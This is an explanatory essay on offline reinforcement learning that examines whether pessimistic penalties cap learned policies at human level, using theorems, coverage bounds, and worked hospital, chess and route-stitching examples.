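# Does Offline Pessimism Keep AI Systems from Surpassing the Humans They Learn From?

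## What does it mean to penalize actions that human data rarely covers?

In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, without trying any actions itself. It suits fields where experiments are slow, costly or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. Nobody would let a half-trained program try out treatments on patients, but hospitals hold years of records of what doctors did and what happened next.

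Most offline reinforcement learning methods are pessimistic. They penalize actions that are rare in the training data, because the data offers little evidence of how those actions would turn out. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this caution the field's dominant design principle. When the data comes from people, the penalty pulls the trained system toward what people usually do, which raises the suspicion that the system can never do much better than people.

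### States, actions and the people in the record

A state is the situation at the moment of decision, such as a patient's symptoms and test results. An action is one of the available choices, such as a drug. A reward is a number that scores the result. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$; a doctor's prescribing habits amount to a policy, and so does a trained program. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the average total reward it collects. The value of a single action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterward.

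The demonstrators are the people whose decisions are recorded in the data. The behavior policy, $\pi_\beta$, is the policy that produced the data, and it is often a mixture of many demonstrators' policies. If nine in ten doctors give a certain kind of patient drug A and the tenth gives drug B, the behavior policy assigns the drugs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even though no single doctor chooses at random.

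The simplest way to learn from such a record is behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Offline RL also uses the rewards and aims to improve on the record. Levine and colleagues point out that this requires answering "what if" questions, since a policy that does better than the recorded one has to do something different.

How well it can answer them depends on support and coverage. The support of the behavior policy is the set of actions it gives a nonzero probability. With finite data researchers need a cutoff, and Ni and colleagues count an action as supported in a state only if its share of the recorded actions there exceeds a small threshold. Coverage is more demanding, and describes how well the data represent the situations a particular policy would encounter and the actions it would take. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline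 Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure it with ratios, the simplest of which is the largest value of $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$. A policy that always prescribes a drug doctors chose once in a hundred cases has a ratio of 100. If no doctor ever prescribed the drug, the ratio is infinite.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

The obvious plan is to estimate the value of every action from the record and pick the highest. Offline, this can fail badly, and a problem with one state and one decision is enough to show why. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, take actions with true average reward $\mu(a)$, noise of variance 1, and $N(a)$ recorded tries each. The average of the recorded rewards then follows a normal distribution:

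$$\hat\mu(a) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(a),\, 1/N(a)\big)$$

Although each estimate of an action's value is right on average, the largest estimate is too high on average. Estimates based on few tries vary widely, so a rule that picks the maximum tends to pick one that is far above its true value by chance.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give an extreme example in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. One of 1,000 actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 tries of it. Each of the other 999 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains one try of each. About ten of those single tries will succeed by luck, giving those actions a perfect average. The good action will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 tries, so its average will be lower. Picking the action with the highest average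 therefore selects a nearly worthless one more than 99.99 percent of the time, despite overwhelming evidence for the good one.

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from picking the choice with the highest estimated value. The bound depends on the largest overestimate among all the choices. Underestimates matter much less, because only one good choice needs to avoid them.

Choosing among a thousand actions that were each tried once resembles a task with many states, where choosing a whole policy is like choosing one action from a huge list. Twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million deterministic policies. Most policies in a realistic task are bad, and a record of expert decisions covers only a few.

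Longer tasks add another problem. Algorithms such as Q-learning fit the value of an action to a target,

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ the next state, $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, and $a'$ the action that the policy in training would take next. The record may contain no example of $a'$ in $s'$. In that case $Q(s',a')$ is an extrapolation, and training steers the policy toward the actions whose extrapolated values are too high. The error then enters the target for the preceding state, and so on backward. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with a simulated running robot in which performance first rose and then collapsed as training continued, and larger datasets did not generally prevent it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a similar result: standard algorithms trained on a fixed dataset ended up worse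 than the mediocre policy that had produced it.

Online reinforcement learning, which collects data as it goes, largely corrects such mistakes. When the policy tries an overrated action, it receives less reward than estimated, and the estimate falls. Online algorithms often add a bonus to uncertain actions so that the policy will try them. In offline learning, the policy can't try actions to correct its estimates, so Jin and colleagues flip the bonus's sign to make it a penalty.

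### Four kinds of penalty

Pessimism means ranking actions by a cautious estimate of their value, one that is lower where the data leave more doubt. The most literal version subtracts an uncertainty penalty:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is a margin wide enough that, with high probability, the estimate is off by at most $\Gamma$. In the example with 1,000 actions, Hoeffding's inequality, at 99 percent confidence for all the actions together, gives a margin of about 0.025 for the good action and about 2.5 for each of the others. The good action keeps a cautious value of roughly 0.965, while an action that looked good by luck drops from 1 to about −1.5, so the good action ranks first.

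Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, builds the caution into training. It chooses the value function $Q$ that minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

The first term lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution that typically concentrates on whichever actions currently look best. The middle term raises the values of recorded actions, and the last term fits the recorded rewards. If an overrated action is missing from the record, nothing offsets the first term's downward push on its value.

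A support constraint acts on the policy directly. It allows any policy that avoids actions below a cutoff $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat Q(s,a)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(a \mid s) = 0 \ \text{ wherever } \ \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \le \varepsilon$$

The last family charges the policy for being unlike the behavior policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat Q(s,a)] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

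The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, in units called nats. It is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the penalty per nat.

These penalties differ in ways that matter for the question of a human ceiling. Suppose the record contains a million patients in the same state, 1 percent of whom (10,000) received drug B, and captures whatever led their doctors to choose it. Drug B is rare but well measured, so an uncertainty penalty subtracts less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy can still choose the drug if its results are better. A support constraint with a cutoff of one in a thousand lets the policy prescribe it every time. A KL penalty subtracts about $4.6\alpha$ for doing that, and would subtract the same amount if the record held a billion patients. Conservative Q-learning also penalizes rarity, since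 its penalty grows with the ratio $\pi/\pi_\beta$, but Kumar and colleagues show that the $\alpha$ needed for a cautious estimate shrinks as data accumulate.

So an uncertainty penalty depends on how uncertain the learner is, while the others depend on how rare an action is in the data or how much the learner's behavior differs from the data. More data removes the uncertainty but not the difference. When Buckman and colleagues increased the dataset to 200,000 samples in a small grid world, the learner with an uncertainty penalty approached the best possible policy, while the one penalized for distance from the data policy did not. They also tested a distance penalty on simplified Atari games, using data that mixed a trained program's moves with random ones. In Freeway, the penalized learner barely improved on imitation, although at some mixtures a learner with no penalty played almost perfectly.

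Levine and colleagues describe a starker case, in which the behavior policy picks every action with equal probability. No action is rare, so there is little reason for caution, but a KL penalty still discourages the learned policy from settling on the best action.

Methods penalize distance from the data policy mostly because distance is easier to compute than uncertainty. It is hard to get reliable error margins from neural networks, and a bad margin makes the policy either too cautious or too risky. Buckman and colleagues show that a distance penalty is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty with the crudest possible margin, one that treats every departure from the data policy as completely uncertain.

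A penalty's effect also depends more on how it varies across actions than on its size. Subtracting the same amount from every action's estimated value would leave the ranking unchanged. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove in *Generalization in offline RL* that a mild but uneven penalty can lead to worse generalization than a severe one that respects the symmetries of the task.

### The argument for a ceiling

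Ni and colleagues write that classical offline RL in effect bounds improvement by the quality of the behavior in the dataset. They connect this with a broader claim by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, that human data alone put a ceiling on improvement. Laid out in steps, the suspicion runs as follows:

1. The data record what people did.
2. The penalty favors actions that the data cover.
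3. So the trained policy acts much as people do.
4. A policy that acts much as people do performs no better than people.
5. So the trained policy cannot be superhuman.

The data record both human actions and their outcomes, which let an algorithm separate people's good decisions from their bad ones. Behavior cloning ignores the outcomes. Buckman and colleagues note that imitation can never improve on the quality of the policy behind the data, whereas pessimistic methods sometimes can.

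The penalty favors actions that the data covers, but how human-like the resulting policy is depends on the kind of penalty, its strength, and whether we look at single actions or whole sequences. Most of these penalties apply to one action at a time, so a policy can take a familiar action at every step and still produce a sequence that no person ever produced. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and can then make one with onions and carrots.

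Concluding that a policy can perform no better than people because it acts like them seems to me the weakest step in this kind of argument. Performance depends on which human actions the policy picks and how consistently it picks them.

This is the most doubtful step in the argument, because a policy that always makes the right choice does better than a person who makes it nine times in ten.

The argument is stronger for actions that nobody took. Levine and colleagues observe that if the data contain no route to some high reward, it may be impossible to discover one. Steier (2025) similarly notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner inherits its coverage from the behavior policy and cannot improve it. Pessimism is only part of the cause, because removing the penalty would let the policy take untried actions but would provide no evidence about which of them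 are good.

### Three thresholds

"Superhuman" can mean at least three things. Suppose demonstrator $i$ has value $J(\pi_i)$ and contributed a share $w_i$ of the recorded cases. A policy $\pi$ might then surpass:

- **the average demonstrator**, if $J(\pi) > \sum_i w_i J(\pi_i)$;
- **the best demonstrator**, if $J(\pi) > \max_i J(\pi_i)$;
- **anything people do**, if its value exceeds what any person achieves, whether or not that person is in the record.

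A chess program could beat every amateur whose games it trained on and still lose to a grandmaster.

Performance guarantees compare a pessimistic learner with any policy that the data cover well, so they test whether favoring covered actions ties the learner's performance to the average demonstrator's. Experiments with flawed or partial demonstrations test the claim that a system that acts like people can't outperform them, comparing it first with the average demonstrator and then with the best. Game-playing systems anchored to human play are a harder test of the same claim, because their opponents can include the strongest players alive.

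With language models, it is unclear whether the penalty keeps a policy human-like at all. That depends on how far a given KL budget lets the policy move and on what the model could already do before reinforcement learning. These models also generate their own attempts during training, so their data are no longer purely human. When the penalty measures distance from a model trained to imitate people, that model only approximates human behavior, and it may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where caution matters most.

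## What is a pessimistic learner guaranteed to achieve?

A learner that subtracts a margin of error from each estimate will, with high probability, do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. This comparator policy can be the average doctor's, the best doctor's, or one that no doctor follows. The benchmark is therefore the best policy that the data cover well, which may perform much better than the people who produced the data.

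### Three treatments

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who were all in the same state. Doctors chose treatment A 895 times, B 100 times and C five times. The learner scores each treatment by its recorded success rate minus a penalty, which for a treatment with $n$ trials is

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. At 95 percent confidence, a treatment's true success rate lies within $\Gamma$ of its recorded rate.

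| Treatment | Trials | Recorded success rate | Penalty | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 895 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.555 |
| B | 100 | 0.75 | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| C | 5 | 0.80 | 0.607 | 0.193 |

The learner picks B. Suppose the true rates of A and B equal their recorded rates, and C's true rate is 0.95. The doctors' average success rate is then about 0.617. The learner does better, at 0.75, but it misses the best treatment, so a doctor who always prescribed C would beat it.

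Five trials gave little reason to trust C, though, because a treatment that works half the time has about a 19% chance of succeeding in at least four of them. If C had succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, its cautious score would have been 0.646, and the learner would have picked it.

B's cautious score of 0.614 is slightly below the doctors' average, so 1,000 records are enough to make B the cautious choice but too few to prove that it beats current practice. With 10,000 patients treated in the same proportions, B's score would rise to about 0.707. C would have 50 trials, and if it succeeded at its true rate, its score would be about 0.758. The learner would then switch to C, even though doctors choose it for only one patient in 200.

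### Why the guarantee holds

The proof for a single decision takes one line. Let $r(a)$ be the true value of an action, $\hat r(a)$ its estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ its margin, and suppose that every true value lies within its margin. If the learner picks $\hat a$, the action with the highest cautious score, then for any comparator action $c$

$$r(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat r(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat r(c)-\Gamma(c)\ \ge\ r(c)-2\Gamma(c)$$

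The first step holds because a cautious score is never above the true value, the second because the learner picked the highest score, and the third because the estimate for $c$ is off by at most $\Gamma(c)$. The loss relative to $c$ depends only on the uncertainty about $c$. Having a thousand badly measured alternatives does no harm, since the learner prefers one only if its cautious score is higher.

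In the hospital example, the learner can fall short of A by at most 0.09 and of B by at most 0.27. For C the bound is 1.21, which is useless for success rates between 0 and 1. (Margins that hold for all three treatments at once would be about 14 percent wider, and the learner would still pick B.)

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to sequences of decisions with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last decision, estimates the value of each action, subtracts the margin and picks the action with the highest result. That cautious value then becomes part of the target for the decision before, and so on back to the start. For a task with $H$ steps, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

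$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The right-hand side sums the margins along the path the comparator $\pi_c$ would take. Jin and colleagues state the theorem with the optimal policy as the comparator, and Jiang and Xie show that the same proof works for any other policy.

Poor decisions elsewhere in the record do not change the bound, even when they make up most of the data and lower the demonstrator's average. Jin and colleagues note that this is how the learner can outperform the demonstrator.

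Without pessimism, the standard guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the learner might consider. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree of decisions in which every path is a separate policy. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million paths, so however the data are collected, at least one path makes up less than a millionth of the data. A pessimistic learner needs the data to cover only one good path well.

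The theorem holds even if the learned policy is very different from the behavior policy, and the demonstrators can choose actions in any way, including by learning from earlier cases. But outcomes must depend only on the recorded state and action. If doctors reserve B for patients who look healthier and the record leaves that out, B's success rate is inflated and the margin does not account for it.

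### How much coverage is enough?

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage with a single number. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the corresponding share of the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

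$C^{*}$ is the coefficient of the optimal policy. If the data come entirely from an optimal expert, $C^{*}=1$. In the hospital example, the coefficients for always prescribing A, B and C are about 1.1, 10 and 200. Always prescribing C is optimal, so $C^{*}$ is about 200.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a single decision and $N$ records, the cautious rule's expected loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C^{*}/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the optimal action is ten times rarer in the records, the rule therefore needs about ten times as many records for the same guarantee.

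A demonstrator's share of the data limits the coefficient for that person's policy. Suppose demonstrator $i$ produced a share $w_i$ of the data and faced the same mix of starting situations as everyone else. Each combination of situation and action is then at least $w_i$ times as frequent in the data as it would be under that person's policy, so the coefficient for that policy is at most $1/w_i$. If a doctor treated 5 percent of the patients, for example, the coefficient for that doctor's policy is at most 20.

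With enough data, a pessimistic learner performs nearly as well as the best demonstrator, even if nobody labels which records are that person's. But if the best demonstrator is a doctor who saw only mild cases, the data may not show how that doctor would treat severe ones. The learner can also be guaranteed to do better than every demonstrator, because combining parts of different people's trajectories can produce a policy that the data covers and that outperforms all of theirs.

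For longer tasks, the bounds grow with the number of states and the length of the task. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, prove a loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3 S C^{*}}{n}}$$

for $S$ states, $H$ steps and $n$ recorded episodes, again up to logarithmic factors, and show that this rate is the best possible in the worst case. In a task with a very large number of states, such a bound is too loose to certify anything. It still shows what the loss depends on, and the average skill of the demonstrators does not appear in it.

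### What no algorithm can do

Lower bounds show how much of the loss comes from the data and how much from the algorithm. Two hospitals could have identical records, including four successes in five trials of C, even though C's true success rate is 0.95 in one and 0.50 in the other. A rule that prescribes C on this evidence does well in the first hospital and badly in the second, and a rule that avoids C does the reverse, so no rule based on these records does well in both.

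Rashidinejad and colleagues make this precise for single decisions. When $C^{*}$ is at least 2, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least order $\sqrt{C^{*}/N}$ on some problem, which matches the cautious rule's guarantee up to a logarithmic factor. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for environments that follow a linear model. For every algorithm, some environment and dataset lead to an expected loss of at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. Their upper bound is larger only by factors that depend on the length of the task and the number of features in the model.

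These results imply that when a pessimistic learner misses an excellent action that is rare in its data, much of the loss comes from the shortage of evidence. A less pessimistic algorithm would lose as much on some other problem.

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, for single decisions, no penalty weight is optimal at every level of coverage. As the weight grows, the cautious rule turns into choosing the most common action in the record. The error of that choice falls exponentially in $N$ when the best action makes up more than half the record, but the choice can fail completely when the best action makes up less than half.

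The hospital example is close to this point. If the penalties were doubled, A would score 0.509 and B 0.478, so the learner would pick A. Its success rate of 0.60 would then be slightly worse than the doctors' average. Any multiplier above about 1.66 would lead to the same choice. An uncertainty penalty can therefore keep a learner at the human norm when it is much larger than the evidence warrants.

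### How an untried action can be well covered

An action that people seldom took can still carry a small uncertainty penalty, because the penalty does not depend on rarity itself. For instance, if a treatment always has the same result in a given state, a single trial reveals it. Yin and Wang base their penalty on the measured variance of outcomes, and in a fully deterministic environment their bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

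A larger gap between uncertainty and rarity opens up when actions share structure. Jin and colleagues describe each situation and action by a list of numerical features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assume that rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in those features. The penalty is then

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the confidence level and $\Lambda$ adds up $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the records, plus a small regularization term. The penalty is small whenever the data pin down the combination of features that the action uses, even if nobody ever took that action.

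For example, suppose a hospital has 300 patients who received neither of two drugs, 300 who received only drug X and 300 who received only drug Y. Their success rates are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.60. No patient received both. If the drugs' effects add up, then the predicted rate for the combination is

$$0.55+0.60-0.35=0.80$$

Each of the three averages has a variance proportional to $1/300$, so the variance of the prediction is proportional to $3/300$, or $1/100$. The prediction for the untried combination is therefore as precise as an average from 100 trials. The same formula as before gives a penalty of 0.136 and a cautious score of 0.664. Drug Y alone scores 0.522, so the learner prescribes the combination, which no doctor in the record has tried.

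Because no record contains the combination, its ratio $C^{\pi}$ is infinite. Jiang and Xie replace the ratio with a measure of whether the data contain all the directions in feature space that a policy uses, and by that measure the combination is well covered. A support constraint would forbid the combination, and a KL penalty on the distance from the doctors' policy would be infinite. An uncertainty penalty based on the additive model allows it. If the model is right, a learner with this penalty outperforms every doctor in the record, including one who always prescribes Y.

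If the drugs interfere with each other, the true success rate of the combination might be 0.20. The learner would still give it a cautious score of 0.664, because the margin allows for chance errors in the three averages but not for a mistake in the additive model. More data of the same kind would move the score further from the true rate. With 100 times as many patients, the margin would shrink to 0.014, and the learner would be almost certain that the rate was 0.80. The data could not reveal the error, because none of those patients would have received both drugs.

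The full theorem requires a demanding assumption that the values the learner fits at every step, which already include the penalties from later steps, are also linear in the features. Jiang and Xie show that the usual way of ensuring this amounts to assuming that the entire environment is linear in the features. Practitioners who use neural networks often treat the last layer as the features and apply the same penalty formula, which breaks the guarantee. Steier warns that applying bounds for linear models to arbitrary features from a deep network can create misleading confidence, and lists offline learning with a wrong model among the field's poorly understood problems.

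### Is pessimism the best rule?

In the hospital example, a learner with no penalty would have done better. It would have picked C, which had the highest recorded average, and achieved 0.95. Pessimism helps in cases like the earlier one with 1,000 actions. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that it can help even with two, using a problem in which choosing the action with the highest average loses nearly 0.3 in expectation, however large the dataset. The bad action gets rarer as the dataset grows, so its average stays unreliable.

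Whether this makes pessimism the best rule overall is disputed. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu, 2022) describes a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues, who judged rules by their worst-case loss over all problems. By that standard, pessimism is only one of many equally good rules. It is favored only if the loss on each problem is weighted by how hard it is to estimate the optimal policy's value. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues uses such a weighting, dividing the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path.

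Gabbianelli and colleagues accept that the question is open, but reply that the plain worst case misses an advantage of pessimism. Every rule does badly on the hardest problems, where the data barely cover the best policy, but pessimism gives a better guarantee relative to the policies that the data do cover.

They demonstrate this in a setting where a learner chooses an action in each of $n$ rounds but sees only the reward of an action that a fixed behavior policy chose. If the learner's reward estimates are slightly pessimistic, the bound on its total shortfall gets smaller as the behavior policy covers the comparator better. The usual analysis of the same algorithm without that adjustment gives a bound that depends on the rarest action, whatever the comparator. With the proportions from the hospital example, and ignoring constants, the standard bound for a comparison with treatment A would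 be about 13 times larger. A looser bound doesn't prove worse performance, but the two versions could also perform quite differently in their experiments.

I find the reply persuasive as far as it goes, because a hospital that wants assurance about how a learner compares with its own best-documented practice will find a guarantee relative to a comparator more useful than one about the hardest imaginable problem.

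The cautious rule in the hospital example maximizes the worst-case success rate. A learner can also be cautious by minimizing the worst-case regret, the shortfall from whatever turns out to be the best action. Jiang and Xie point out that this generally leads to a different policy. C's true rate could be anywhere from 0.193 to 1, so ignoring C risks a large regret. The policy that minimizes the worst-case regret gives C to about 36 percent of patients and B to the rest. A designer who wants to avoid missing a rare breakthrough can therefore choose a cautious objective that still leads the learner to try C.

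Jiang and Xie also describe a learner that maximizes its worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy, such as the doctors' current practice. If the true environment is among those the learner considers plausible, the resulting policy is never worse than the reference.

### Actions that the data do not cover

Rashidinejad and colleagues write that the cautious rule has "absolutely no basis" for finding the best action in a state if that action never appears in the data and no shared structure links it to actions that do. An action that people sometimes take can be missing by chance, and the resulting loss shrinks as the dataset grows. If people never take the action, the loss can be permanent.

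Yin and Wang bound the part of the shortfall that more data can't remove. They treat every unrecorded action as a dead end that earns nothing from then on, and measure how often the optimal policy would take one. Suppose a treatment lasts ten steps, each worth at most one point, and at the sixth step the optimal policy gives 20 percent of patients a drug that no doctor has ever used. For those patients, the sixth through tenth steps are worth up to five points, so the learner may fall short of the optimum by as much as one point out of ten on average, no matter how many episodes the hospital records. Their extreme case is a "clumsy doctor" who always uses the same treatment.

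A pessimistic learner can still improve on the demonstrators when $C^{*}$ is infinite. Steier concludes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, but this is true only of closing the gap to the optimal policy. Jiang and Xie note that the guarantee remains informative when the data miss the optimal policy, because another good policy can serve as the comparator.

The theorems do not show how good the missing actions are. In the example with the unused drug, one point is the most that could be lost, and the drug might be only slightly better than the standard one. The theorems also do not show how far the best covered policy exceeds human performance. That depends on how much the demonstrators' choices varied and how many good actions they left untried.

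## How can a policy that stays within human data outperform the humans?

A policy can outperform people even if it takes only actions that people take. It can avoid the mistakes individuals make, choose the better of the actions people took in each situation, or join the good parts of different attempts. Avoiding individual mistakes does not require rewards, so a model that only imitates people can sometimes do it.

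### Averaging away individual mistakes

Suppose three chess players face the same three positions, each of which has one good move. Each player blunders in a different position and finds the good move in the other two. A model that imitates their pooled games plays the good move two-thirds of the time in every position, so on average it does as well as they do. A model that always plays the most common move in each position gets all three right.

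Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove both results in general. They assume $k$ experts, with a randomly chosen one supplying the action in each recorded situation. Given unlimited data, a model trained to imitate them learns the mixture of their policies, $\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s)$. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so

$$R(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\pi_i)\ \le\ \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

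Plain imitation therefore can't beat the best expert. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely actions, can change this. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Near zero, it almost always takes the most likely action, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always taking the most likely action would.

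Strong pessimism can have the same effect, because a large enough penalty on uncertainty also makes a learner pick the most common action. If that action is usually right, even a learner that is far too cautious can outperform every demonstrator.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training three models to predict the text of game records from Lichess, a free online chess server. The three training sets included only players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models never received the rules or a view of the board. Each model was rated on 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. The 1500 model did not surpass the players in its data.

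Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how varied the players' mistakes are. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random errors. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. However, three models are a small sample, and because most middle-game positions occur only once, the measurement mainly covers openings and endgames.

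A low temperature helped mainly in a small share of positions. It raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some. This is consistent with a weak player playing reasonably for most of the game and then blundering at a decisive moment.

Voting doesn't correct mistakes that people share. If all three players in the example blundered in the third position, the most common move would be a blunder. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the favorable case with simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. Each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and was randomly wrong about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature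 of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often have the same misconceptions.

They also show that plain imitation can beat every expert if people contribute more data on what they know best, which the theorem of Zhang and colleagues rules out by assumption. Consider a lawyer and a doctor who each answer questions correctly only in their own field, and a test divided equally between the fields. Each scores 50 percent. If 90 percent of the legal answers in the data come from the lawyer and 90 percent of the medical answers from the doctor, a model that copies the data scores 90 percent. For any two experts, the value of the mixture is

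$$R(\bar\pi)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(\pi_1)+R(\pi_2)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g_1-g_2)(r_1-r_2)\big]$$

where $g_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the data on a question and $r_i$ is that expert's expected reward on it. The last term is positive when experts tend to supply more of the data where they are better.

Averaging can thus make a policy better than the best demonstrator, as it did in chess. But the chess models were far from surpassing all human play. The one trained on players rated up to 1000 was likely to lose more games than it won against Stockfish's weakest setting. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. In long tasks, though, consistency alone could be enough to surpass people. A person who gets each of 100 decisions right 99 percent of the time completes the series without a mistake only 37 percent of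 the time. If a policy trained on many such people made the usual choice every time, it could almost always complete the series without a mistake, using only choices people already make.

### Choosing the better of the recorded actions

A policy that learns from rewards can choose an action that most of the humans didn't choose. In the earlier hospital example, voting would select treatment A, while a learner that used the outcomes could select B, which worked more often.

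Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches for tasks whose total reward never exceeds 1. They bound how far each falls short of the optimal policy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$\text{behavior cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}$$

$$\text{conservative offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}$$

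for $S$ states, an effective task length of $H$ steps and $N$ records. $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient from the previous section, which equals 1 when the data come from an optimal policy. As data accumulate, every term shrinks except the first one for cloning. A clone of the hospital's doctors would keep prescribing A to most patients however many records it had.

The formulas exaggerate the difference, though. No policy can lose more than 1 in these tasks, so the first term of cloning's bound is uninformative once $C^*$ exceeds $1+2/H$, which is 1.02 for a task of 100 steps. A $C^*$ above that threshold doesn't show that cloning does badly.

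When the data come from an optimal demonstrator, no policy can outperform the demonstrator, and cloning has a better bound on loss than offline RL. If $SH/N$ is 0.01, the bound is about 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline RL. Kumar and colleagues prove that every algorithm must lose at least on the order of $SH/N$ on some problem of this kind. The data already show the right action in every state they contain, so knowing the rewards doesn't help there. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the data, where neither method has any information unless it can generalize from similar states.

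Real experts are rarely optimal at every step, and when the data is only nearly optimal, the structure of the task matters. Kumar and colleagues call a state critical if only a few actions there are good enough. A robot reaching for a cup can approach it in many ways, but it has to close its gripper correctly. A vehicle has many acceptable directions in an open area but few in a narrow doorway.

In noncritical states, offline RL can quickly learn from rewards that many actions are acceptable, while cloning copies the demonstrator's habits, including the occasional bad action. Kumar and colleagues prove that one offline RL method does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, if a trajectory contains about one critical state on average. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the data contain every action in every state. Offline RL has no such advantage on a path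 along a cliff, where every state is critical.

If the recorded outcomes show that some action works better than the usual one, a policy can outperform the average demonstrator by choosing it. The policy can outperform the best demonstrator only if different people are best in different situations, or if the best person is inconsistent. If one doctor always makes the best recorded choice, a policy confined to recorded choices can at best match that doctor.

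### Joining parts of different attempts

*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes stitching as combining segments of different trajectories into new trajectories that are absent from the data. Suppose two people drive from home to a station by different roads, and both cross the same bridge:

| Trip | Home to bridge | Bridge to station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
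| First driver | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Second driver | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Stitched route | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

An algorithm such as Q-learning finds the stitched route by working backward. At the bridge, the second driver's road takes 10 minutes and the first driver's takes 30, so the best remaining time from there is 10 minutes. Adding this to the time for each road from home gives totals of 20 and 40 minutes. The data doesn't need to include the whole 20-minute trip. Cloning only the best recorded trips would not find it, because every recorded trip takes 40 minutes.

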